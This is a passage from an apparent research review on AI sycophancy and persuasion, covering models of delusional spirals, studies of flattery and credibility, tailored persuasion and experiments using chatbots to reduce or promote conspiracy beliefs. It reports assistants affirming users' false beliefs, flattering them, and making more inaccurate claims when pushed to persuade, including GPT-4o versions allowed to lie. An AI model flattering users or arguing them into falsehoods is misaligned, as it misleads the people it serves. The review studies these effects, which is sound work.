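Chandra and colleagues also suggest that people can resist sycophancy no better than their ideal users can. That is doubtful, because someone who ignores the assistant will never spiral, however poor their reasoning. The unaware user is vulnerable because they treat every reply as impartial and revise their belief accordingly. A stubborn person might learn less from a good assistant but also be harder for a sycophantic one to mislead.

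### How much depends on the assumptions?

In both models, the unaware user treats each reply as an independent piece of evidence. The experiments on repeated sources suggest that people often do something similar, at least with claims they cannot easily check. Batista and Griffiths also cite research on web searches, which found that people tend to search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't spontaneously correct for the slant their wording introduces. They may also fail to correct for the way their wording slants an assistant's replies.

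The simulated assistant also draws two new facts every round, whereas a real assistant discussing a narrow theory may have only a few relevant facts and repeat them in different words. If an assistant presented one fact in 12 different ways, a careful user would count it once and go from 50% to 60% confidence, while someone who counted each version as new evidence would pass 99%. Yousif and colleagues and Weaver and colleagues found effects of repetition that suggest many people would end up in between.

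The size of each step is also an assumption, since Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than estimating them from data. In the number puzzle, people who never found the rule became about 10 points more certain after two confirming sequences. A rise from 80% to 90% would match the simulation, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 per reply, but a rise from 57% to 67% would imply a factor of only about 1.24. Going from 50% to 99% would take 22 net affirming replies at a factor of 1.24 and 49 at 1.1.

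Real assistants also mix supporting and opposing points. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the default assistant's considerations supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. At that ratio, if each consideration multiplied or divided the odds by 1.5, a user would need to hear about 50 of them before the supporting ones outnumbered the opposing ones by 12. The simulation also gives every fact the same weight, which may be why it doesn't fit that experiment, where people on average moved away from their first inclination.

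The user's initial confidence also matters. A user who begins only 10% sure of a falsehood needs 17 net affirming replies to reach 99%. At first, they also voice the falsehood only one time in ten, so a sycophantic assistant mostly supports the truth. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals were rarer when users started more confident of the truth, although sycophancy still made them more common. The model therefore applies best to questions on which the user has no firm view or already leans towards a mistake.

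Neither model lets the user consult a friend, a book or another website. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds outside information to a mathematical model in which a user can settle into either a true or a delusional view. Genuine outside evidence can move the user back to the true view, but only if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback that keeps the delusion in place.

Chandra and colleagues' numbers give a rough idea of how strong contrary evidence must be to undo this certainty. After 12 net affirming replies, the odds in favour of the false belief are about 130 to 1. Suppose the user then reads an article whose evidence is ten times as likely if the belief is false. The odds fall to 13 to 1, which leaves the user 93% sure. If they return to the assistant, they will voice the false belief in most rounds and probably regain their certainty. Evidence 130 times as likely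 if the belief is false would bring them back to 50%, though they could spiral again. The same article would have reduced their certainty from 50% to 9% if they had read it before the conversation.

Finally, the simulated conversations last for up to 100 rounds, far longer than the chats used in experiments to measure certainty. Cheng and colleagues' live chats, for example, lasted eight turns. Even if every reply supported the user and multiplied the user's odds by 1.5, someone who began 50% confident would reach 96% after eight turns, just short of the threshold. Short experiments can test whether the first few affirming replies raise certainty, but they cannot show whether the effect keeps accumulating, as it does in the model. It might level off once the user has heard the assistant's best arguments, or the user might get bored and stop.

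## Does flattery itself persuade, and why do people trust an assistant that agrees with them?

In the simulations of delusional spirals, users treat each reply as evidence and have no feelings about the assistant. Real people also form an opinion of the assistant, which can change how much weight they give its replies. Praise might make users like an assistant and so believe it more readily. Agreement might make it seem fair and knowledgeable, although an assistant that agrees with everyone has shown neither quality. Psychologists studied both effects between people long before chatbots existed, in research on ingratiation and source credibility.

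### Ingratiation and its central risk

Ingratiation means winning someone's liking through praise, agreement or favours. The psychologist Edward E. Jones gave the classic account in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. The tactics he described include complimenting people and adopting their opinions, which are also the two main ways an assistant affirms its users.

Jones saw that ingratiation is hardest when the flatterer has the most to gain. An employee has the strongest reason to flatter a boss just before a promotion decision, when the boss also has the strongest reason to suspect compliments. A skilled flatterer therefore has to hide the motive, for instance by disagreeing about small things. Someone who objects to the layout of a report before admiring its argument seems more sincere than someone who admires all of it.

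Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with the tactic and with how transparent the attempt was. In a later meta-analysis, Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) found that ingratiation correlated with favourable ratings at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies, equivalent to differences of roughly 0.7 and 0.4 standard deviations.

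These figures measure what people think of the flatterer. A boss who likes a flattering employee may still doubt the employee's sales forecast, so we can't tell from them how much flattery makes people believe a flatterer's other claims.

People are poor judges of flattery aimed at themselves. Roos Vonk found in 2002 that people who were flattered judged the flatterer more favourably than onlookers did, apparently because they wanted the compliments to be true.

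Flattery can make people like the flatterer even when they see through it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had students read a leaflet in which a clothing store praised their sense of style and invited them to shop there. The motive was obvious, and students who had time to think discounted the compliments. Students who had to answer within a few seconds rated the store more favourably. Chan and Sengupta interpret the quick answers as a gut reaction that persists alongside the considered one, and found that the gut reaction had more influence on what people later intended to do. But the students were rating the store that flattered them, not judging whether a factual claim was true.

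### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether people respond to flattery from a computer as they do to flattery from a person. *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on how computer messages affect mood, describes the guessing game that the 41 participants played. Each participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed what it was. Participants also suggested new questions for the game, and the computer commented on their suggestions.

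Fogg and Nass told one group that the computer's praise reflected the quality of their suggestions, and another that the praise had nothing to do with them. The remaining participants received neutral messages. People who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more highly of the computer than those who received neutral messages. Their ratings resembled those of people who believed the praise was sincere.

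With about 14 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so it doesn't establish that meaningless praise works as well as sincere praise. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a 2010 book by Clifford Nass and Corina Yen, describes a similar result with practice tests. Participants thought a computer that gave random praise was as smart as one that evaluated their answers, even though the researchers had told them that the flattering computer couldn't evaluate anything.

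Attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success. In a flattery experiment with 158 students in Australia, Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) found that only those with a lot of computer experience reacted as people do to human flattery. In *AI’s Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) revisits his 2006 test of the theory behind these experiments, that people treat computers as social actors. Students in that test took a computer's praise and blame more at face value than people do with a human teacher, whose motives they try to guess.

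Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated another well-known experiment on the theory, in which people had been more polite about a computer when that same computer asked for their opinion of it. She found no politeness effect for desktop computers and suggested that the theory may hold only for new technology. Her experiment did not involve flattery, and chatbots are newer and talk far more like people than desktop computers do. Still, the 1997 result is a weak basis for predicting how people respond to chatbots today.

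The one finding about belief in Fogg and Nass's experiment is that flattered participants rated their own performance higher even though they knew the praise carried no information about it. Praise therefore seems able to directly improve what people believe about themselves. The political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* similarly found that people rated themselves further above average after talking to an affirming assistant.

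### How a credible source affects opinion and certainty

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy a listener thinks a speaker is. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on four disputed questions, such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible at the time. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four questions, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when the source was credible, compared with about 7% when it was not.

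The difference had disappeared four weeks later. Students seemed to remember the article's argument better than their reasons for distrusting it. If the same happens with chatbots, a user who discounts an assistant's agreement today may later remember only that their theory seemed to hold up.

Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research concluded that credible sources are generally more persuasive, with many exceptions. In one exception especially relevant to affirmation, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that people who already favoured a proposal supported it more after a message from a moderately credible source than after the same message from a highly credible one. They probably felt a need to supply supporting arguments themselves when the speaker seemed less able to. An assistant that tells people what they already think may therefore gain less from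 being credible than one that tries to change their minds.

Most of this research measured opinions rather than certainty, and the link to certainty comes from the self-validation work described earlier. Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) had people read a message before telling them its source. Learning that the source was credible made people more confident in the thoughts they had already had about the message. When the arguments were strong, those thoughts were mostly favourable, so a credible source was more persuasive than a less credible one. When the arguments were weak, people had thought of objections, so the credible source was *less* persuasive.

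This means that a chatbot's reputation could make users more certain only if its arguments first make them think "yes, that's right". If a chatbot they consider expert gives a weak argument, they might trust their doubts more.

Credibility can also strengthen resistance. Tormala and Petty (2004) found that people who resisted an attack on their opinion became surer of it if they thought the attacker was an expert, presumably because an opinion that survives an expert's criticism seems well founded. In the political experiments, however, challenging chatbots lowered certainty on average, so this can't have been the main reaction.

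### Why agreement looks like good judgment

People rarely have independent information about how good an assistant is. They can, however, compare its answers with what they already believe. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The user is 80% sure of a claim. An expert would agree with the claim if it is true and the expert gets it right, or if it is false and the expert gets it wrong:

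$$P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{expert}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

A guesser would agree half the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the user's estimate that the assistant is an expert from 50% to 60%, because 0.74 is 60% of 0.74 + 0.50. Disagreement should lower it to 34%. The surer the user is, the more the answer affects the assistant's reputation:

| User's certainty in the claim | Chance of expertise after agreement | Chance of expertise after disagreement |
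|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 99% | 64% | 18% |

A user who is almost certain of something false would have good reason, from their own point of view, to dismiss an assistant that corrects them. Disagreement also lowers their trust in the assistant more than agreement raises it. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used similar reasoning in 2006 to explain why newspapers slant their reporting towards what readers already believe.

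The reputation then carries over to other questions. If the same user asks about a claim on which they have no view, the assistant's agreement with the claim would make them 74% sure of it, compared with 70% without the earlier agreement. This gain is small, but it could grow over many conversations.

This reasoning is sound as long as the assistant forms its answers independently. If it agrees because the user has stated a view, its agreement gives the user no good reason to consider the assistant more expert or to become more certain of that view.

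Judgments of fairness follow a similar pattern. In 1985, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each side thought the reports were biased against it. People who think they see an issue as it is tend to regard a balanced account as slanted and an account that matches their own view as neutral. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which people judged algorithms fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favoured them.

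### How people rate affirming and challenging chatbots

Participants in the political experiments saw affirming chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to favour one side. Participants also chose to talk to affirming chatbots over challenging ones. According to Hedrih, the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the result is unlikely to come from one party's supporters alone.

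Two other studies measured trust on numerical scales. The table shows the main results.

| Study and comparison | Rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts: affirming minus disapproving assistant | Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | +0.43 |
| | Trust in its morals (0 to 7) | +0.45 |
| | Quality of its replies (1 to 7) | +0.46 |
| | Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | +0.61 |
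| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions: accuracy-first minus default assistant | Trust (1 to 5) | −0.52 |
| | Respect (1 to 5) | −0.78 |
| | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | −0.64 |

Cheng and colleagues measured trust in the assistant's ability by asking whether it was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. The conversation gave people little evidence about any of these qualities beyond whether the assistant took their side. The researchers measured trust in its morals by asking about qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. The disapproving assistant had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and many people would distrust a human adviser who did the same.

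Naveed and Fain used a gentler comparison, telling the accuracy-first assistant to be respectful and to disagree only when it had reason to. People still found it less respectful. The two assistants told to be agreeable did no better than the default one on respect, satisfaction or trust. An assistant seems to lose more trust by disagreeing than it gains by agreeing more enthusiastically. This fits both the worked example above and Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not want more sycophancy than the default assistant offered.

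However, the accuracy-first assistant may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain varied agreement and tone together, so they cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. If people disliked the tone, a developer could fix that without making the assistant agree more.

It is less clear that people see an affirming assistant as especially objective. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the affirming assistant as for the disapproving one. They apparently thought both assistants were neutral and failed to notice that neither was. In the political experiments, by contrast, people readily accused the challenging chatbot of bias. Perhaps people arguing about gun control expect partisanship, while people asking for advice about a quarrel expect an outside view and accept unwelcome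 advice as part of that.

None of these ratings were about beliefs that researchers could show to be false. Someone who trusts an assistant because it agrees with them about a four-day working week isn't necessarily trusting a bad source.

### Agreement with and without compliments

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested the effects of agreement and praise separately. They had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. They chose the topic because opinion was closely divided, with 45% of people in a pretest in favour and 40% against. Every version opened with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then supported that opinion and played down the other side, while the other two kept giving both sides. One version of each kind added compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other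 kept a neutral, professional tone. The chats lasted about six minutes.

Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere". Sun and Wang reversed the scores to measure how authentic the assistant seemed on a seven-point scale:

| Tone | Supported the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

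Agreement made the assistant seem more authentic on its own but less authentic when combined with compliments. This matches Jones's account, in which agreement is effective until people notice the motive behind it. Twenty-six participants who received both agreement and compliments expressed suspicion in their written comments, and one compared the assistant to a "yes man". A participant whose assistant agreed in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement but explained it by saying, "I think I was making good points".

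That comment describes a plausible way for agreement to create unwarranted confidence. The assistant had been instructed to agree with whatever the participant said, and he took its agreement as a sign that his arguments were strong. In a University of Florida summary, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognize excessive flattery, but that a quiet change of opinion is much harder to detect.

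The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. It was statistically significant as a whole (p = 0.033), but the margins of error suggest that neither the 0.48-point drop nor the 0.38-point rise would be significant on its own. Participants also barely noticed the compliments. They rated the complimentary versions 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 on a seven-point scale of how encouraging, warm and complimentary the assistant was.

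The effects on trust are also indirect. Sun and Wang show that the combination of agreement and tone predicted how authentic the assistant seemed, and that authenticity predicted trust. Agreement also seemed to build trust by making people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. This irritation and fault-finding scored 2.09 with the agreeing versions and 2.75 with the balanced ones, and people who reacted this way less rated the assistant as more reliable and expert.

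Opinions about self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who started with a positive or negative opinion, the share who held it at least as strongly afterward was 73% with neutral agreement, 68% with complimentary agreement, and 57% to 60% with the balanced versions. Sun and Wang did not test these differences for significance, and with about 56 people per version, the differences could be due to chance. The average change was slightly smaller with the agreeing assistants (0.34 and 0.40 points) than with the balanced ones (0.45 for both). Participants did not rate their certainty, so the experiment measured trust in the assistant but not confidence in a belief.

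Rehani and colleagues developed the Social Sycophancy Scale, which supports the distinction between agreement and flattery. In two studies, with 291 and 295 people, they correlated each part of the scale with trust in the chatbot.

| Part of the scale | Example of a statement | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Appeared eager to please A" | −0.26 and −0.34 |
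| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation" | 0.24 and 0.25 |

People gave lower ratings for information quality to chatbots they found obsequious, and higher ratings to those they found enthusiastic. These are correlations, and may partly be because people who already distrust chatbots see more flattery in them.

The raters were also reading a stranger's conversation, in which the chatbot flattered the stranger, "A". People who receive flattery judge it more kindly than onlookers do, so obsequiousness probably reduces users' trust in their own assistant less than it reduced the raters' trust. The same difference may explain why uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust here but increased it in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the assistant agreed with the person rating it.

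### When users suspect a motive

A subordinate who flatters a boss wants something, and the boss knows it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) identifies this self-interest and "communicative slavishness" as the two defining features of sycophancy between people. A chatbot shows plenty of the second, but most users have no obvious reason to think it is seeking personal gain. They may therefore give its agreement more credit than they would give the same words from an employee.

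Some users do suspect a motive, which they attribute to the company. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some people saw closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as a way to keep them using the product. Others tested the assistant by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad, or by asking the same question from a different point of view, and lost trust when it approved of everything.

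People post about flattery only if they have noticed it, so the forum cannot show how common such suspicion is. Noticing it also did not always put people off. Noshin and colleagues report that some users who were isolated or coping with trauma sought affirming replies for emotional support.

### Warm tone, and a human or AI label

Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were in imagined conflicts. They took replies that endorsed or criticized the user and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there", while keeping the content the same. If affirmation persuaded people because they liked the assistant, the friendlier replies should have persuaded them more.

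Tone did affect what people thought of the assistant, which recalls Sun and Wang's results. When the tone was machine-like, people gave the affirming reply 0.61 points more moral trust than the critical one. A friendly tone raised moral trust in the critical reply by 0.41 points but did not raise it in the affirming one, and the published estimates imply that the affirming reply's lead disappeared. People were also more likely to want to use the assistant again after the affirming reply, but the friendly tone reduced that difference from 0.83 points to 0.26. Friendliness seems to make criticism easier to accept and agreement a little suspicious. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the change in likelihood of use was barely statistically significant.

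A separate test varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people generally trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person. The endorsement influenced them just as much either way.

In both tests, people's opinion of the source changed, but the effect on their judgment stayed about the same. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that affirmation works mainly by making the assistant seem likeable or trustworthy. But both tests were about blame in a conflict, where people can weigh the reasons without relying on the adviser's expertise. Credibility should matter more for questions most users can't work out for themselves, such as whether a drug is safe. The tone test also varied friendliness, not praise, so we don't know whether compliments on a user's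 judgment would have had an effect.

### Does praise change beliefs or keep people listening?

The most direct evidence that praise affects opinions about an outside subject comes from *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026). Its participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The information either favored or opposed the system, and the tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the tone had a smaller but significant effect of its own.

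Tone affected attitudes independently of the information, which looks more like a good mood making people view the subject favorably than like praise making arguments more convincing. If praise had made the arguments more convincing, flattered people should have moved further in whichever direction the information pointed. The effect may also be smaller for beliefs that people care about, since few people hold firm opinions on ranked-choice voting. And the researchers measured attitudes to a policy, not certainty or false belief.

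Other evidence suggests that praise adds little to persuasion. In the political experiments, one-sided facts made people more certain, whereas validation mainly increased their enjoyment. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, flattery predicted people's choices less well than any other measure of sycophancy. The exception is what people believe about themselves, because praise such as "you have a real eye for scale" is itself a claim about the user's ability.

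That could still matter for false beliefs, because a person who thinks more highly of their own judgment has reason to be surer of their theories, even theories the assistant never mentions. But no experiment described here has shown that praise raises self-regard and, through it, certainty in a particular false claim.

Praise may instead work indirectly, by keeping people talking to an assistant that then has more opportunities to give them one-sided evidence. People enjoyed validation, chose affirming chatbots over challenging ones and said they were more likely to come back. Within a single chat, though, Naveed and Fain found no sign that agreeable assistants kept people talking longer. People exchanged an average of 3.3 messages with the most agreeable assistant and 3.6 with the accuracy-first one, which were not significantly different. The evidence for return visits is mostly people's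 stated intentions and their choices between an assistant that agrees and one that argues.

Praise alone probably does little to make people more confident in false claims about the world. Agreement seems more likely to have this effect because it can make an assistant look competent and fair to someone who is already mistaken, especially when the assistant does not gush. An assistant that calmly confirms a false theory with a few selected facts and no compliments may therefore entrench it more than one that calls the user a genius.

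## How persuasive are AI models, and does tailoring to the person add anything?

One-sided facts seem to do more than compliments to make people surer of what they already think. Facts also account for most of the effect when AI models are used to change people's minds, which researchers have studied much more. In the largest set of experiments, a short conversation with a model moved political opinions by about 9 points out of 100, and giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. This leaves open how much a profile matters for affirmation, because the researchers decided in advance which side the model would argue, while a profile can change which side an ordinary assistant takes.

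### Tailored messages before chatbots

Health campaigners, advertisers and political parties tailored messages long before chatbots. Psychologists call this personalized persuasion, and Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* traces the idea back to Aristotle. A leaflet urging someone to stop smoking could greet them by name or mention that they smoke 15 cigarettes a day. It could stress the cost of cigarettes if the reader worries about money, use a livelier style for an extravert, or address the reader as a fellow parent.

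*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a way to group tailoring techniques by purpose. Some get readers' attention by signaling that the message is meant for them. Others give readers feedback about themselves, such as how their smoking compares with other people's. A third kind, content matching, addresses whatever is most likely to decide what the person does. A standard leaflet with the reader's name at the top is therefore a much weaker test of tailoring than a leaflet that addresses the reader's own reasons for smoking.

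In a 2021 review, Jacob Teeny and colleagues argued that matching a message to a person can make it feel right, make the person think harder about it, or make them more confident in the thoughts they have while reading. In 1998, Richard Petty and Duane Wegener found that people read messages more carefully when the messages matched their motives, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

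Tailoring can also backfire when it misjudges the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations and found that mismatched messages consistently did worse than generic ones.

Across many studies, tailoring has small to moderate benefits on average. Seth Noar and colleagues (2007) combined 57 studies of tailored printed health materials and found a correlation of 0.074 between receiving them and changing behaviour, or about 0.15 standard deviations (SD). Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) combined 702 tests of messages matched to people's motives and found a correlation of about 0.2, or 0.4 SD.

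Part of the difference is probably due to what the studies measured, since smoking and diet are harder to change than opinions. The comparison message also matters. When a study compares matched messages with mismatched ones instead of generic ones, the measured benefit of tailoring includes the harm done by the mismatch.

### The largest test of AI persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of how well AI models persuade people. It reports three experiments in the UK with 19 models and 707 political positions. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once and represents 42,357 different people.

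Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The model argued for the position the researchers had chosen, whatever the participant thought. The effects below are differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation, except where the table compares two versions of a model.

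The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest gave the model the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it. Another trained the model on conversations that included this information and nine other facts, such as the person's age, party and confidence in their view. The third used the same details to choose the most promising of several possible replies. None added more than 1 point. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 8.5-point effect that models had without personal information.

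Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Added effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | +0.4 points | 8.5 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | +1.6 | 10.6 |
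| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | 8.6 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | +3.6 | 6.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift the participant's view. At every turn, the program scored at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, but some kinds of training added nothing.

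The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation, not the whole benefit of adapting to a person. Even without a profile, a model could respond to what the participant wrote. Answering people's own points could explain some of the advantage of conversations over written messages, although a conversation also gives a model more room to present facts.

### More facts, less accuracy

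Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing. The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide plenty of facts and evidence. They were less persuasive when instructed to make moral appeals or draw people out than when simply instructed to be as persuasive as they could.

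The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, with a very wide margin of error (0.09 to 0.99). The instructions also differed in other ways, so the number of claims may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern held across models and training methods as well as instructions, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all versions tested.

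Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than inaccurate, according to an automated check whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the models made more factual claims, they usually made more errors. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A participant would therefore have read about nine inaccurate claims instead of about two.

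The errors seem to be a by-product of the extra claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model often can't produce 25 good claims for one position. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

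A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. This effect was a change in how much they agreed with a position, not in how sure they were. The researchers did record participants' confidence in their views, but as information for the models to exploit, not as an outcome.

### Why other studies found larger benefits from tailoring

One widely cited result in favour of tailoring contained an error. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

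When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, the odds that they would agree more strongly with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked that information. When GPT-4 also lacked it, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same information.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of tailoring. The paper originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) explains that this came from a calculation error. The corrected odds are 48.7% higher with personal information, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07).

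This result is compatible with either no benefit from tailoring or a large one. A standard formula converts the interval to about −0.02 to 0.45 standard deviations (SD). If opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study typically lay 25 points from the average, the study's 0.43-point gain was about 0.02 SD. That falls inside the range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Tailoring may also have had more opportunity to help in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its points carefully. A model with nine minutes and 25 claims can cover most of the arguments that might persuade someone, so predicting which one will work matters less.

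Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to particular psychological profiles, such as an advertisement for an extravert. *I understand your perspective* (2026) reports that the personalized messages were significantly more persuasive than the non-personalized ones. But participants mostly rated how persuasive they found a message, which is different from changing their mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

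The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* measured behaviour. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the study where people had written appeals for their own demographic group, but not in the study where they had written for several groups. Tailoring may help only when the writer, human or AI, understands the reader well.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a more direct comparison by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. A model argued against participants' political views in a generic paragraph, in a paragraph tailored to their demographic details, or in conversation. Neither the tailored paragraph nor the conversation was much more persuasive than the generic paragraph. In a much larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring added little, but they found a clear advantage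 for conversation.

Sample size can explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose the changes in people's opinions typically vary by 15 points. Reliably detecting a 0.43-point benefit from tailoring would then take about 19,000 people per group. With 150 per group, the benefit would be statistically significant only if the estimate was at least 3.4 points, about eight times as large. Small studies that report a significant benefit therefore probably overstate it.

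*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization, so meta-analysis cannot yet settle whether tailoring to the person makes AI models more persuasive.

### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

Unlike most political opinions, most conspiracy theories make claims that are true or false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they gave for it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later.

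The measure is unusually close to confidence in a false belief. Participants described a theory and their reasons for believing it, and a model turned the description into a single statement. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their confidence that the statement was true, from 0 ("Definitely false") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely true").

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why these conversations work. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 believers talked with a GPT-4 model, either under the original conditions or with one feature changed. Participants began at about 82 on average.

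| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told not to use evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. In that version, the model still told people the theory was false, but it relied much more on stories and on the harm such beliefs can do. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so smaller effects of the other features could have gone undetected.

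The second experiment included a control group that talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. Confidence fell by 1.4 points in that group, by 14.6 points after a full conversation about the theory, and by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the participant's reasons. Relative to the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%).

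The experiments can't show what tailoring contributes, because every version responded to the theory the participant had described. The model never gave participants strong evidence against their theory without taking into account their own reasons for believing it. The version without evidence does show that knowing someone's reasons achieves little if the model offers no facts or arguments in reply.

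Costello and colleagues also tested whether explaining a belief affects how sure people are of it. One group rated their confidence before describing the evidence for their theory, and the other rated it afterwards. Confidence averaged 82.5 in the first group and 80.5 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. So writing out their case did not noticeably make these believers surer. But their confidence was already high, and people with weaker views might respond differently.

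### Talking people into false beliefs

A model with enough facts to correct a belief may also have enough to create one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false.

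The table shows the average change in confidence. Except where the table says otherwise, the models had permission to lie.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
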